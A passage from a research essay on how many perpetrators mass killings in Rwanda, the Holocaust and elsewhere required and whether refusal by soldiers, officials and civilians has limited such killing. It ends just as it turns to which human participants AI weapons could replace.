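In 2002 Straus interviewed 210 prisoners in 15 Rwandan prisons, choosing most of them at random from lists of people who had confessed and been sentenced. He avoided detainees awaiting trial, who had more reason to lie, and people who denied taking part, because they could not describe how an attack worked. He asked each prisoner how many people had joined the attack and how many cellules they came from. A cellule was Rwanda's smallest administrative unit, with about 1,100 inhabitants on average. An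 attack by 50 people from two cellules counted as 25 participants per cellule.

Of the 210 prisoners, 166 could answer both questions, and their answers averaged 22 attackers per cellule. The attacking groups averaged 116 people, and only one prisoner said he had acted alone. Straus then scaled the per-cellule figure up to the whole country.

| Step | Perpetrators |
|---|---|
| 22 attackers in each of 5,852 cellules where genocide occurred | 128,744 |
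| Raise 22 to 30–35, because different people joined on different days | 175,560–204,820 |
| Add 10,000 of the roughly 40,000 soldiers and militiamen | 185,560–214,820 |
| Use only 15–20 per cellule in 11 communes with few Tutsi or an early RPF takeover | 178,300–207,560 |
| Round | 175,000–210,000 |

The result equals 14 to 17 percent of Hutu men aged 18 to 54. Straus checked it against the number of people in prison. Rwanda was holding about 110,000 people on genocide charges, and its courts had acquitted 19 percent of those they had tried, which suggests about 89,100 actual perpetrators in custody. He thought roughly as many again were dead, abroad or free, which would bring the total to 178,000, though the doubling is a guess.

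The main estimate also includes a guess. The interviews produced the figure of 22, but Straus raised it to 30–35 based on his fieldwork, and this adjustment accounts for between a quarter and a third of the final total. The figure of 22 may itself be too high, because a sample of prisoners over-represents cellules with many attackers. If one cellule had 10 attackers and another had 40, the average would be 25, but an interviewer who asked all 50 attackers about the size of their group would get an average answer of 34, because most of them came from the bigger group. On the other hand, the sample included no soldiers and missed many of the worst killers, who had died or were still in Congo. A true figure of 150,000 or 250,000 would not be very surprising.

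### Who did most of the killing

Straus's prisoners admitted to killing 0.7 people each on average. He uses this number to illustrate how unequal the killing may have been. In his example, there were 500,000 victims and 200,000 perpetrators, of whom 180,000 were ordinary civilians and 20,000 were soldiers, militiamen and zealots. At 0.7 each, the civilians would have killed 126,000 people. The other 20,000 perpetrators would have killed the remaining 374,000, or 75 percent of the victims, at about 19 each.

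He warns that the exact numbers are probably wrong. The 20,000 is an assumption, and the 0.7 average comes from prisoners' reports of their own killings, which he trusted less than most answers because prisoners have good reason to understate them. The table below changes only the 0.7 and keeps his other assumptions.

| Average victims per ordinary perpetrator | Ordinary perpetrators' share of deaths | Hard core's share of deaths | Deaths per hard-core killer |
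|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 25% | 75% | 19 |
| 1.0 | 36% | 64% | 16 |
| 1.4 | 50% | 50% | 12 |
| 2.0 | 72% | 28% | 7 |

If the prisoners admitted to only half of what they did, ordinary perpetrators killed as many people as the hard core. If they admitted to only a third, ordinary perpetrators killed far more. The death toll affects this split much less. Verpoorten (2020), in *How Many Died in Rwanda?*, found that the 1991 census had undercounted Tutsi and put the number killed at 562,000 to 662,000. If the 0.7 figure stays the same, that raises the hard core's share of the killings to about 80 percent.

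The illustration also fits poorly with the evidence on weapons. A Rwandan government study, whose accuracy Straus could not verify, attributes 14.8 percent of deaths to firearms, close to the share in Kibuye. Even if the 20,000 caused all of those deaths, about four in five of their victims must have died some other way. So if a small minority did most of the killing, guns were not the main reason. Its members were probably people who travelled from one massacre to the next, or who took the lead when a search party found somebody.

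### What the community courts found

Rwanda later tried genocide suspects in gacaca, or community, courts. Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell (2023), in *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda*, matched the records of about 1.6 million trials to count each defendant only once. They estimate that the courts found between 229,069 and 234,155 people guilty of a violent offence, slightly more than Straus's range. Another 618,164 to 654,152 people were found guilty only of property crimes. The total is 847,233 to 888,307 people.

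The two methods are very different, so their agreement on violent offenders is reassuring. But both depend on the Rwandan justice system, which convicted some innocent people and never reached some guilty ones. Earlier estimates from less complete gacaca data were much higher. The political scientist Omar McDoom estimated 423,000 participants, and the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated 510,000 "participations", which may count some people more than once.

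Including people guilty only of property crimes almost quadruples the count. Whether to include them depends on the question being asked. A neighbour who took a dead family's cow did not help to kill them, and the killing could have gone ahead without that neighbour. But organisers recruited attackers partly by promising loot, so the looting as a whole was not incidental to the killing.

Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues also found that 11 percent of people accounted for 25 percent of the violent crimes, which is far less concentrated than Straus's illustration, in which 10 percent of perpetrators did 75 percent of the killing. The two aren't directly comparable, because the first counts crimes and the second counts killings. A court might convict a soldier once for an attack that killed forty people, and many of the most active killers never came before a gacaca court, so the trial records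 can't be used to identify who killed the most people.

Much of the disagreement about Rwanda comes from researchers putting the same word on different groups.

| Who counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anyone guilty of a genocide crime, including theft | 847,000–888,000 |
| Anyone guilty of a violent offence | 229,000–234,000 |
| Anyone who joined an attack on civilians (Straus) | 175,000–210,000 |
| "Hard-core" killers (a guess by the political scientist John Mueller) | 50,000 |
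| Soldiers, militiamen and zealots in Straus's illustration | 20,000 |
| Members of the elite who directed the genocide (a list by the group African Rights) | 600–700 |

People can quote the top row to argue that genocide needs a whole society, or the bottom rows to argue that a few criminals can carry it out. The counts also cover different periods. Rwandan law covers crimes from October 1990 to the end of 1994, while Straus's count covers about a hundred days.

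### The death camps and the people behind them

Few people staffed the places where the Nazis killed most of Poland's Jews. Operation Reinhard was the German plan to murder the roughly two million Jews of the General Government, a part of occupied Poland. Its personnel killed about 1.7 million people, about 1.5 million of them in three camps (Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka), according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Operation Reinhard (Einsatz Reinhard)*. The historian Yitzhak Arad writes in *Operation Reinhard* that each camp had 20 to 30 SS men and 60 to 120 auxiliaries, mostly Ukrainians. That makes 240 to 450 people across the three camps at any one time. Odilo Globocnik, the SS general in charge, reported in 1943 that 434 men had worked on the operation.

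Dividing 1.5 million by 450 gives more than 3,300 deaths for each member of the camp staff, a ratio about a thousand times higher than Rwanda's. This ratio excludes the 600 to 1,000 Jewish prisoners held in each camp, whom the SS forced to do much of the labour and then killed and replaced, in the early months often within days or weeks. They were victims and do not belong in any count of complicit people, but without their forced labour the SS could not have run the camps with only 450 staff.

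Bringing the victims to the camps also took people. Höfle, an SS major on Globocnik's staff, led a team that arranged men and transport for the deportations. Regional SS and police commanders usually led the round-ups, with help from the civilian authorities. An office in Berlin continued to handle the salaries, leave and benefits of the camps' German staff, most of whom had come from the Nazi programme that murdered disabled people.

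The biomathematician Lewi Stone estimated the scale of this work in a study published in January 2019. He used Arad's railway data on 480 deportation trains from 393 Polish towns and ghettos. The camp staff murdered almost everyone soon after arrival, so the trains show roughly when people died. Live Science's *1.32 Million Jews Were Killed in Just Three Months During the Holocaust* gives his totals for the 100 days from 27 July to 4 November 1942 as about a million deaths in the three camps, 301,000 in shootings and 91,000 at Auschwitz. Stone's own total is 1.47 million, or nearly 15,000 a day.

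He compares this with about 8,000 a day in Rwanda, based on 800,000 deaths over 100 days. Verpoorten's estimate of Tutsi deaths would put the Rwandan rate at 5,600 to 6,600 a day. Christopher Browning, a historian of the Holocaust, points out in the same article that the Holocaust's average rate over its four main years was lower than Rwanda's, but its peak rate, in Stone's three months, was higher than Rwanda's peak.

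The timing is more useful here than the ranking. The pace rose sharply after Hitler and Himmler demanded in July 1942 that the SS speed up the killing and finish by the end of the year. In The Conversation's *Quantifying the Holocaust*, Stone writes that the pace slowed only as victims ran out. A shortage of staff or equipment therefore did not cause the slowdown. The rise is harder to interpret, because Treblinka, the deadliest of the three camps, opened in the same month as the order.

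Shooting required many more people at the killing site. The Einsatzgruppen, mobile SS and police units that followed the German army into the Soviet Union, had only 3,000 men, and in nine months they organised and helped carry out the shooting of more than half a million people. That is about 170 victims per man, but Waffen-SS units, police, the army, Romanian forces and local collaborators all helped, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Einsatzgruppen*. At Babyn Yar, a ravine outside Kyiv, a small Einsatzgruppe detachment and larger SS, police and Ukrainian units shot 33,771 Jews in two days. Holocaust Denial on Trial, a website that answers Holocaust deniers, says the Einsatzgruppen organised hundreds of thousands of local volunteers into formal units.

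Some evidence suggests that the number of shooters limited the killing at first. The Einsatzgruppen began by shooting mostly Jewish men. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Einsatzgruppen and Other SS and Police Units in the Soviet Union*, the murder of entire communities began in late July 1941, after larger SS and police units had arrived. A shortage of shooters could explain this pattern, but so could a decision in Berlin to widen the killing and send more men to do it.

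*Neuere Täterforschung* (Bajohr 2013), a review of newer research on perpetrators, gives a figure of 200,000 to 250,000 German and Austrian perpetrators for the Holocaust as a whole, a larger group than historians once assumed. With 5.4 to 5.8 million Jewish victims, that is 22 to 29 deaths per perpetrator, compared with two to four in Rwanda. The real ratio for the Holocaust was lower, because the figure leaves out collaborators from Lithuania, Latvia, Ukraine and elsewhere, whom nobody has counted reliably.

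Here too it is unclear who counts as a participant, and Worldcrunch's report on Bajohr's research raises the cases of the men who drove the trains and the guards who stopped people escaping. In recent years, German prosecutors have charged former camp staff with contributing to systematic killing, without accusing them of any particular murder. Court records would be a very poor guide to the number of participants, since prosecutors accused about 170,000 people and German courts convicted only about 7,000, or roughly 3 percent of Bajohr's total.

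### How small a group can do it

Mueller (2000) argues in *The Banality of “Ethnic War”* that small bands of criminals, football hooligans and opportunists, recruited by politicians, did most of the damage in Croatia, Bosnia and Rwanda while most people stood by, often bewildered. He rejects the view that the violence was a war of neighbour against neighbour. Valentino argues more generally, in *The Perpetrators and the Public*, a chapter of *Final Solutions*, that a small, organised minority can carry out a mass killing of unarmed people and needs little from the wider public except that they do not interfere.

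Mueller's examples from Bosnia involve small groups. In Višegrad, Milan Lukić and about fifteen armed companions forced the town's 14,500 Muslims to leave. Five or six men controlled Teslić. No more than thirty Serb and Muslim extremists carried out the violence that tore Srebrenica apart in 1992. Even the feared paramilitary force of the Serbian gangster known as Arkan had a core of 200 men and perhaps 500 to 1,000 in all.

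But these are mostly cases of expulsion, which takes far fewer people than killing. A few violent men can empty a town by frightening the inhabitants into running away. Mueller notes that a warning that Arkan was coming could be enough. People who want to kill a population have to stop it from leaving, which takes guards and roadblocks. Mueller treats the largest single massacre in Bosnia, at Srebrenica in 1995, as a partial exception to his argument, because the regular army apparently carried it out. Small bands can also add up to many people. A United Nations commission counted at least 83 paramilitary groups in Croatia and Bosnia, with between 36,000 and 66,000 members.

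For Rwanda, Mueller reasons that 50,000 hard-core killers would have been enough, because if each killed one person a week for 100 days, more than 700,000 people would have died. That many killers would be about 2 percent of Hutu males over thirteen. He allows that 200,000 people may have taken part, but considers this figure rather high even if it includes people who only manned roadblocks or pointed out where Tutsi lived.

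Later counts contradict Mueller on that point. Straus left out people who only manned roadblocks or gave information, and still reached about 200,000. The gacaca estimate is higher still. Mueller's arithmetic shows that 50,000 people could have done the killing if each found a victim every week, but not that they did. His broader claim that a minority did most of the killing may still be right, but it has the same weakness as Straus's illustration, because nobody knows how many people the ordinary participants killed.

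Critics of the small-group thesis reply that killers need a lot of help from people who never strike anyone. Rwanda had an unusually dense administration before the genocide. Verpoorten mentions the *nyumbakumi*, who were each responsible for ten houses and knew everyone in them. They reported to the leaders of cells and sectors, and the population records included each person's ethnic identity. With about 1.4 million households, there must have been roughly 140,000 of these posts. Not all of the people in them helped the killers, but 50,000 attackers with help from even a fraction of them would have known where to go without searching 1.4 million homes.

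Passive support is harder to count, and calling bystanders perpetrators would make the word useless. Mueller thinks that about as many Hutu hid Tutsi as told the killers where to find them, and that most people withdrew. If so, the killing required most people to do nothing and a fairly large minority to do something small, such as answering a question or standing at a roadblock. His evidence and his critics' evidence are compatible on this. Mueller and his critics differ mainly over whether the people who did small things were indispensable, and counting them cannot settle that, because a campaign may attract far more participants than it needs.

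### Would more guns have meant fewer killers?

Rwanda's killers had few firearms, but there were very many of them. Their numbers may have made up for the shortage of guns, in which case a better-armed regime could have killed as many people with far fewer participants. Straus's illustration suggests how large this effect might be. It attributes about 19 deaths to each hard-core killer and 0.7 to each ordinary perpetrator, so on paper another 6,700 hard-core killers could have replaced all 180,000 ordinary ones.

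More guns would have reduced the number of attackers needed, at least against crowds in churches and schools. Straus notes that one person with an AK-47 or several grenades could easily kill ten people in a single attack, and a crowd of men with clubs could not always overcome people who fought back.

Guns would have helped less in the rest of the killing. More than half of the Kibuye victims whose place of death is known died outside the large massacres, and many people across the country died in searches of houses, fields, woods and marshes. These searches needed many people, such as a line of fifty walking through a marsh, and it hardly mattered what most of them carried. This may be why so many people who took part killed nobody themselves. Straus's figure of 0.7 deaths per participant therefore understates what they contributed.

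The colonel who proposed one gun for every ten households in 1991 wanted to arm civilians on a large scale, and so did Bagosora two years later. These plans also don't suggest that the regime would have used extra guns to manage with fewer people. Guns helped to recruit participants, as they did at the marketplace near Tambata, so with more rifles the organisers might well have had more killers.

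German mass shootings also took large numbers of people, even though the shooters had all the guns they needed. On 3 and 4 November 1943, in an operation called Harvest Festival, more than 2,000 shooters murdered some 42,000 Jews, about 21 each. The victims were already prisoners in labour camps, so this figure does not include the work of finding and gathering them.

The SS looked for a method that needed fewer shooters. It introduced gas vans partly because shooting was inefficient and partly because of its effect on the shooters. But the vans took much longer to kill large groups, and the men then had to remove the bodies, so mass shooting remained the usual method in the occupied Soviet Union. The fixed camps cut the staff at the killing site to a few hundred, but much of the work moved to the police, officials and railwaymen who brought the victims there.

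The number of people needed for a mass killing also depends on how long it can go on. Half as many killers could murder the same number of people in twice the time, if nobody stopped them and the victims could not escape. In Rwanda, the RPF was advancing and had won by mid-July. Organisers who expected to run out of time had a reason to use as many people as they could, whatever weapons they had.

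Straus's regional figures allow a rough test, and in them larger groups of attackers did not go with higher death rates. Attackers per cellule averaged 38 in Butare prefecture and 10 in Gikongoro, but about a quarter of Tutsi survived in each. Tutsi made up a similar share of the population in both, 18 percent and 20 percent in local records from 1987. Kibuye averaged 13 attackers per cellule and fewer than a quarter of Tutsi there survived, while Gitarama averaged 18 and more than half survived.

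That is weak evidence, because each prefecture's average comes from only about 17 prisoners, and one large massacre could distort it. The gacaca records could supply much better counts of attackers for each commune. The test also needs a count of the guns in each commune, which Verwimp could not find.

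## Testing whether refusal has limited mass killing

Roughly 200,000 people joined attacks on civilians in Rwanda, but that number doesn't show whether the organisers had trouble recruiting them. If refusal limits mass killing, we should find cases where a killing stopped, started late or took more money or effort to organise because people would not take part. A good first case is a German police unit whose commander told his men they could refuse.

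### The battalion whose men could step out

*Ordinary Men* (Browning 2024, first published 1992) examines Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of nearly 500 mostly middle-aged, working-class men from Hamburg. In July 1942 the battalion had orders to massacre Jews at Józefów, a village in occupied Poland. Its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, wept as he passed the orders on and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. One man stepped forward, and when his captain began to berate him, Trapp cut the captain off (passage reprinted in LitCharts' study guide, *Ordinary Men*). Ten or twelve others then came forward and turned in their rifles.

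More men evaded the shooting or asked to stop once it had begun. Browning estimates that perhaps 10 percent of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20 percent, did not kill. The others killed about 1,500 people.

Fear of punishment does not explain why so few stepped out, because Trapp had removed it. In later small shootings the officers asked for volunteers or chose men they knew to be willing, and in large ones they did not compel anyone who would not kill. Browning does not think the police's ideological training explains much either, since the surviving material contains nothing that prepared men to shoot women and children. He gives more weight to conformity. The battalion had to shoot even if one man did not, so anyone who stepped out left an unpleasant job to his comrades and risked isolation in a hostile country. Most men who refused said they were too weak to kill, which avoided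 reproaching their comrades.

The killing went on because refusals on this scale did little to hinder the commander. If all 500 men in the battalion had been assigned to shoot 1,500 victims, each would have killed three people. If a fifth of the men had refused, each of the other 400 would have killed between three and four. Refusers also remained useful, since all but the most open critics still had to stand in the cordon and help with round-ups. At some later massacres, auxiliaries or the Security Police did most of the killing. After Józefów, the battalion's men cleared ghettos and loaded trains to Treblinka with little sense of responsibility for the deaths that followed.

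The SS had not picked these men for the work. Browning calls them the "dregs" of the available manpower, and thinks the SS used them because it had no other kind of unit free for duties behind the lines. So men in uniform were scarce in Poland in 1942, but the SS could use nearly any of them for this work.

A much larger refusal might have had a different result. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, an authority figure told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. About two-thirds continued to the strongest shock when they could only hear the victim, compared with 40 percent when they could also see the victim and 30 percent when they had to force the victim's hand onto the shock plate. When other participants, who were working for Milgram, refused to continue, 90 percent of the volunteers stopped as well. Browning warns that no version of the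 experiment matches Józefów, but the peer result suggests that refusal can spread quickly once enough people refuse openly. A dozen men out of 500 may have been too few.

### What it cost to keep men killing

Trapp was an unusual officer, but his battalion was less unusual in not punishing refusal severely. Browning reports that in 45 years of postwar trials no defendant or defence lawyer documented a single case of the supposedly inevitable dire punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. The historian David Kitterman found 135 cases of individuals or groups who refused to execute Jews, hostages, partisans or prisoners of war, and told a conference that none of them had died for it, according to Deseret News' *Not all died for trying to protect Jews*. Refusers whom the SS shot might have left fewer traces, but defence lawyers had a strong reason to look for them. These findings fit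 Leader Maynard's conclusion that few perpetrators anywhere killed only under threat of death.

German commanders mostly assigned men who refused to kill to other duties, which suggests they could easily spare them. A commander who badly needed every man would have made an example of the first to refuse. But the commanders may also have wanted to keep refusals quiet, since a public execution would have shown every other unit that some men were refusing.

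An officer's refusal could hinder the organisers more than a private's. In October 1941 a German infantry battalion commander ordered his three companies to murder every Jew in their areas. One company commander obeyed at once and another reportedly refused, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Ordinary Soldiers*. The third ignored the order until it came in writing, then told his first sergeant to carry out the shootings and withdrew to his office. His reluctance only delayed his company's part in the murders, while the second commander's refusal kept his company out of them.

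One of the four tests for a binding constraint is whether people pay or run risks to get around it. The SS did pay to spare its killers. Lifton recounts in *The Nazi Doctors* that Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, a senior SS commander in the occupied Soviet Union, complained that the shootings had ruined the men for life, and later suffered a breakdown himself. Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz, said gas was chosen because shooting could not have killed the numbers he expected and would have placed too heavy a burden on the SS men.

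The Einsatzgruppen received gas vans after their members complained of mental anguish from shooting large numbers of women and children. The chemist August Becker, who inspected the vans, later testified that his superior had described the strain on the firing squads as no longer bearable. But the vans also distressed the men, who could hear people dying inside and in some units had to unload the bodies themselves. One commander stopped using the vans because, he said, he could not persuade his men to use them. Reluctance changed the method of killing from shooting to gas vans, and then, in his unit, back to shooting.

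At Chełmno, the first extermination camp, the commandant gave his German staff extra liquor and cigarettes and a daily bonus that doubled their pay. He recruited policemen by promising that they would only stand guard, but at least one of them later became a central figure in the killing.

All this shows that it took some effort to find and keep men who could go on killing. It is weaker evidence that a shortage of them limited the number of dead. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum notes that gassing was also less costly, and Höss was thinking about capacity as well as nerves. The museum's *Mass Shootings of Jews during the Holocaust* records that nearly a third of the six million victims died in mass shootings, so reluctance did not stop the shooting. The number of shooters was not an absolute barrier either. Harvest Festival took about 2,000 shooters two days, and thirty-six massacres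 on that scale would have killed as many people as the three Reinhard camps did. The SS had enough men for that, though perhaps not men who could have kept it up for months. Gas probably made it possible to kill faster for longer, and it certainly changed who had to do the killing.

### Radio and armed men in Rwanda

Economists have come close to testing directly whether refusal limited the killing in Rwanda. They asked whether more people took part where someone made an extra effort to recruit them. If willing killers had been plentiful everywhere, extra recruiting would have made little difference.

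The Rwandan radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi and made clear that the government would not punish anyone who joined in. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimates the broadcasts' effect by comparing each village's calculated reception with the number of people the authorities later prosecuted for violent crimes, about 509,000 in all. Reception depended partly on the hills between a village and the transmitters, which had no obvious connection to how violent its people were.

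Villages with one standard deviation more RTLM coverage, a typical difference between villages, had 12 to 13 percent more participants. He found no such effect for another station that did not call for genocide, so owning a radio or living within range of a transmitter was not enough to raise participation. He attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10 percent of the total, to RTLM. Among militia members, he attributes about 16,000 to broadcasts heard in neighbouring villages and 6,000 to broadcasts heard in their own, which suggests that listeners recruited people from nearby villages.

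The figure of 51,000 is probably too high as a count of people, since the later gacaca estimate of violent offenders is less than half his total. A tenth of the gacaca estimate would be about 23,000. Either way, RTLM drew in people who would otherwise have stayed out, and about nine in ten participants would have joined without it. The study measures participation, not deaths.

The arrival of armed men seems to have mattered far more. Rogall (2015), in *Mobilizing the Masses for Genocide*, studied the roughly 50,000 soldiers and militiamen whom the organisers sent out from Kigali and other large towns. Simply comparing villages with many and few militiamen would mislead, because the organisers chose where to send them, so Rogall used rainfall. Militias travelled by vehicle along a few main roads and then on dirt tracks, which heavy rain made hard to use. He compared villages at different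 distances from the main road according to how much rain had fallen on the tracks during the genocide, after allowing for normal seasonal rain and for rain in the villages themselves. Rain on the tracks should affect whether militiamen arrived, but not how much villagers hated their neighbours.

In the version Rogall published in 2021, summarised in *Data and Code* (Rogall 2021), each additional member of an armed group led to 7.3 more civilian perpetrators. The rain-based estimates of this effect are about twice as large as those from a simple comparison of villages. One possible reason is that the organisers sent their men to places where civilians were holding back, which would make militias look less effective in the simple comparison than they were. If so, civilian reluctance led the organisers to use armed men whom they could have sent elsewhere.

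In the working paper, Rogall also calculates that stopping the 50,000 would have cut the number of perpetrators by about 83 percent. He gets this by multiplying 50,000 by roughly 7.3, adding the 50,000 themselves, and dividing by the some 500,000 people prosecuted. The calculation assumes that every militiaman in the country had the same effect as one more militiaman in a village he could barely reach. That is a large extrapolation, and Rogall himself calls the result a back-of-the-envelope figure in his summary. His smaller claim, that armed visitors drew in many people who would not have started by themselves, is much safer.

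Most villages did not refuse once the militias arrived. Rogall tested whether villagers seemed to take part because they were forced or because they were following an example, and in most of the country the pattern looked more like following an example. The militias were too few to overcome a village that resisted, according to the American Economic Association's *Mobilizing the masses to murder* (2021). The pattern fits force in about 9 percent of villages, those with many marriages between Hutu and Tutsi, and Rogall links some of these to accounts of Hutu opposition. The killing in Rwanda therefore seems to have been limited more by a shortage of organisers than by a shortage of killers. A man with a gun and some authority could arrive with a few others and turn villagers into a much larger group of attackers.

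### Butare's two weeks

The clearest Rwandan case of refusal was that of Jean-Baptiste Habyalimana, the prefect of Butare in the south and the only Tutsi prefect in the country. Butare had about 140,000 Tutsi residents, and tens of thousands more fled there. Human Rights Watch's *The Massacres* describes how Habyalimana and the local police commander, Major Cyriaque Habyarabatuma, kept large-scale killing out of most of the prefecture for nearly two weeks.

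Habyalimana refused two summonses or orders from the new government. He told priests not to allow searches without a warrant, sent officials to calm people, and had burgomasters organise patrols and barriers where Hutu and Tutsi served together. The police guarded the border with the neighbouring prefecture of Gikongoro, where killing had started at once. But soldiers murdered Tutsi in the town from 7 April, and on 15 April the burgomaster of one commune, Nyakizu, launched a massacre at a church where about 20,000 people had taken refuge.

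On the evening of 17 April, the radio announced that Habyalimana was no longer prefect. That night an army captain reportedly sent away the soldiers who showed no enthusiasm for killing civilians. Large massacres followed on 18 and 19 April. At Simbi church the attackers killed most of the 3,000 to 5,000 people inside, and at Kansi they killed more than 10,000, Human Rights Watch reports. In two weeks the killers murdered more than half of Butare's Tutsi. Government ministers had publicly called the prefects of Butare and Kibungo failures, according to *17 April 1994*, an entry by Kwibuka, Rwanda's genocide commemoration. Habyalimana was under arrest, and his captors later killed him and his family.

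Large-scale killing was rare while a determined prefect opposed it and became widespread within a day or two of his removal, which is about as strong as evidence of this kind gets. But attackers were already crossing the border in growing numbers, the violence had been spreading inland for several days, and the police commander's men were losing heart. One officer told a caller that Habyarabatuma was angry at the death of two of his policemen and would not intervene again. The prefect would probably have lost control within a week or so even if he had stayed in office.

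Refusal in Butare delayed the killing without visibly reducing it. In Straus's figures, about a quarter of the Tutsi survived there, the same share as in Gikongoro. A delay saves lives only if something useful happens in the meantime, such as a foreign force arriving or people escaping across a border. No foreign troops arrived during the two weeks in Butare, and soldiers and border guards stopped people from crossing into Burundi. Officials, including Habyalimana, even persuaded refugees to give up their weapons and move to assembly points such as churches, perhaps hoping to show that the refugees were no threat. Some of these assembly points soon became massacre sites.

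Refusal by ordinary people was easier to get around. At a barrier near Kansi, Hutu promised not to harm the Tutsi teachers who stood guard with them. They kept the promise, but Burundian refugees killed the teachers. In Maraba commune, policemen found a group looting Tutsi homes and killed one of the looters for refusing to kill. One survivor said the authorities had forced many of the attackers at Simbi to take part. This use of force fits Rogall's finding that organisers needed it mainly where Hutu and Tutsi had intermarried, since Butare had an unusual number of mixed marriages.

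### When the target is the public

In all these cases, the victims belonged to a minority that the state had already set apart, while most of the killers did not. By contrast, a ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd in the capital is asking them to shoot people much like their own families.

From 1939, Nazi Germany secretly murdered Germans with disabilities. Rumours spread, families received implausible death certificates, and Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, denounced the killing. Hitler officially ended the programme on 24 August 1941, just as the mass shooting of Jews in the Soviet Union was expanding. Doctors and nurses went on killing patients less visibly, with drugs and starvation, so the protests changed how patients were killed more than they stopped the killing. No protest by Germans on a similar scale interrupted the killing of Jews in the east.

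Refusal should also matter more in repression because soldiers who will not shoot demonstrators may join them and bring their weapons, whereas a policeman who would not shoot at Józefów left his battalion with one fewer shooter. Each unit can see what the others are doing, and officers have to guess which side will win, so refusal can spread as it did among Milgram's volunteers.

Military refusal had different results in Romania and China in 1989. Romanian soldiers fired on crowds in Timișoara on 17 December, but five days later the army abandoned Nicolae Ceaușescu and his rule collapsed. About 1,100 people died in the revolution, most of them in confused fighting after the army had changed sides. In China, Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused in May to lead his troops into Beijing under martial law. His superiors replaced him, and a court martial later sentenced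 him to five years in prison. The 38th Group Army still took a leading part in the massacre of 3 and 4 June.

In 2011 the Egyptian army announced that it would not use force against the protesters, and President Hosni Mubarak fell eleven days later. The police had already killed hundreds of people. If the generals ever received an order to fire, the army's decision kept the crackdown from becoming much worse. Bahrain's rulers faced less risk of refusal because they and most of their security forces were Sunni, most of the protesters were Shia, and many of the security forces had been recruited abroad. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also sent forces.

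Two more recent cases differ in much the same way. In October 2025 an army unit in Madagascar called on the security forces to refuse orders to shoot at protesters in the capital, and then joined them. The president fled and the unit's colonel took power. In Iran, security forces killed thousands of protesters in January 2026, and no large unit publicly defected. The government admitted to just over 3,000 deaths, and HRANA, a US-based rights group, counted about 7,000. Part of Iran's army had stood aside or changed sides during the 1979 revolution. The new rulers then built the Revolutionary Guards and the Basij militia alongside the regular army, and recruited them for loyalty. Iran has spent a great deal to keep this second army for decades, partly in case the first one refuses to shoot.

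The political scientists Evan Perkoski and Erica Chenoweth made the broadest comparison in *Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings* (2018). They counted a mass killing whenever a government deliberately killed at least 1,000 civilians, a far lower threshold than Valentino's, and found one in just under half of the uprisings they studied. The safest uprisings tended to be nonviolent ones that had no foreign support and won over soldiers. This does not prove that defection prevented the killing, because soldiers are more likely to desert a ruler who is already losing, and such a ruler may be unable to carry out a massacre.

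### Where the contrast breaks down

Refusal seems to limit repression more than genocide, but Syria is a serious counterexample. From 2011 tens of thousands of soldiers deserted, many because they would not fire on protesters. Bashar al-Assad's government relied on units with many men from his own Alawite minority, on militias, on Iran and its allies, and increasingly on artillery and aircraft. It kept power until 2024, and its forces killed well over 100,000 civilians. Assad lost a large part of his army and much of the country because of desertion. Desertion may also have made the war deadlier, because he turned to weapons that took fewer loyal people to kill the same number of civilians.

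Egypt complicates the contrast between genocide and repression in a different way. In early 2011, the army declined to fire on the crowds in Cairo. In August 2013, police and soldiers broke up a sit-in there by supporters of Mohamed Morsi, the Islamist president whom the army had overthrown, and killed at least 817 people in a day. The victims were Egyptians, but by then state television and much of the press were calling them terrorists. Refusal seems to depend less on whether a killing counts as genocide or repression than on whether security forces see the victims as part of their own public, which propaganda can change within months.

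Refusal has also saved lives in a genocide. In March 1943 Bulgaria, a German ally, was preparing to deport Jews from its pre-war territory. Politicians, church leaders and other citizens objected, and the government backed down. About 48,000 Bulgarian Jews survived the war. Bulgaria had not given citizenship to Jews in the parts of Greece and Yugoslavia it occupied. In the same month its forces rounded up more than 11,000 of them and handed them to the Germans, and nearly all of them died.

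In both Bulgaria and Butare, the refusals that mattered came from people with authority over others, and they mattered while those people kept their positions. When a private refuses, somebody else usually takes his place, but a prefect or a bishop can withhold a whole district's cooperation, or at least make it much harder to get. Counting how many killers a campaign could lose without slowing down therefore misses the people whose refusal would hinder it most.

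### Refusals that left no record

Nearly all of this evidence comes from killings that happened. If a colonel sounds out his officers about a massacre, finds them unwilling and drops the idea, there are no victims, no trial and probably no document. Many wars and upheavals have passed without mass killing, and in some of them leaders may have held back from ordering it because they doubted that their men would obey.

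Studying only recorded genocides makes refusal look weaker than it is, perhaps by a lot. Leaders who thought they had enough willing killers were more likely to go ahead, so it is less surprising that shortages are rare in the known cases. Waller's claim that perpetrators are never short of executioners may be true of every recorded genocide and still be a poor guide to how often a shortage has prevented one.

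The surviving testimony has its own faults. Browning's account of the battalion relies largely on statements its members made to prosecutors many years later, when they had good reason to say they had held back. In Rwanda, the courts kept files on people who had attacked somebody and had no reason to keep them on men who stayed at home. *Genocide Theories of Participation and Opportunities for Intervention* criticises researchers for often sorting people into perpetrators, bystanders and rescuers and studying each as a separate kind of person, when the same person could both take part and hold back. Some of Trapp's men shot people when an eager comrade was watching and let people go when he wasn't. Lieutenant Buchmann, the battalion's most open critic, led his men to a killing site at least once, when Trapp was not there to protect him.

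Regimes that survive also hide the refusals they overcome. Romania's army and Madagascar's mutineers had good reason to publicize their refusals, because their side won. A video of Xu Qinxian's court martial reached the public only in November 2025, more than 35 years after he refused to lead his troops into Beijing.

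## Working out which people AI weapons could replace

A government whose soldiers refuse to shoot can look for others who will, as China's leaders did in 1989. Some people think AI weapons matter because they need fewer complicit people, and expect machines to make that search unnecessary. Whether they are right depends on which people in a killing campaign machines can replace, and whether those people's refusal would have mattered.

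### Robot soldiers and Kalashnikovs

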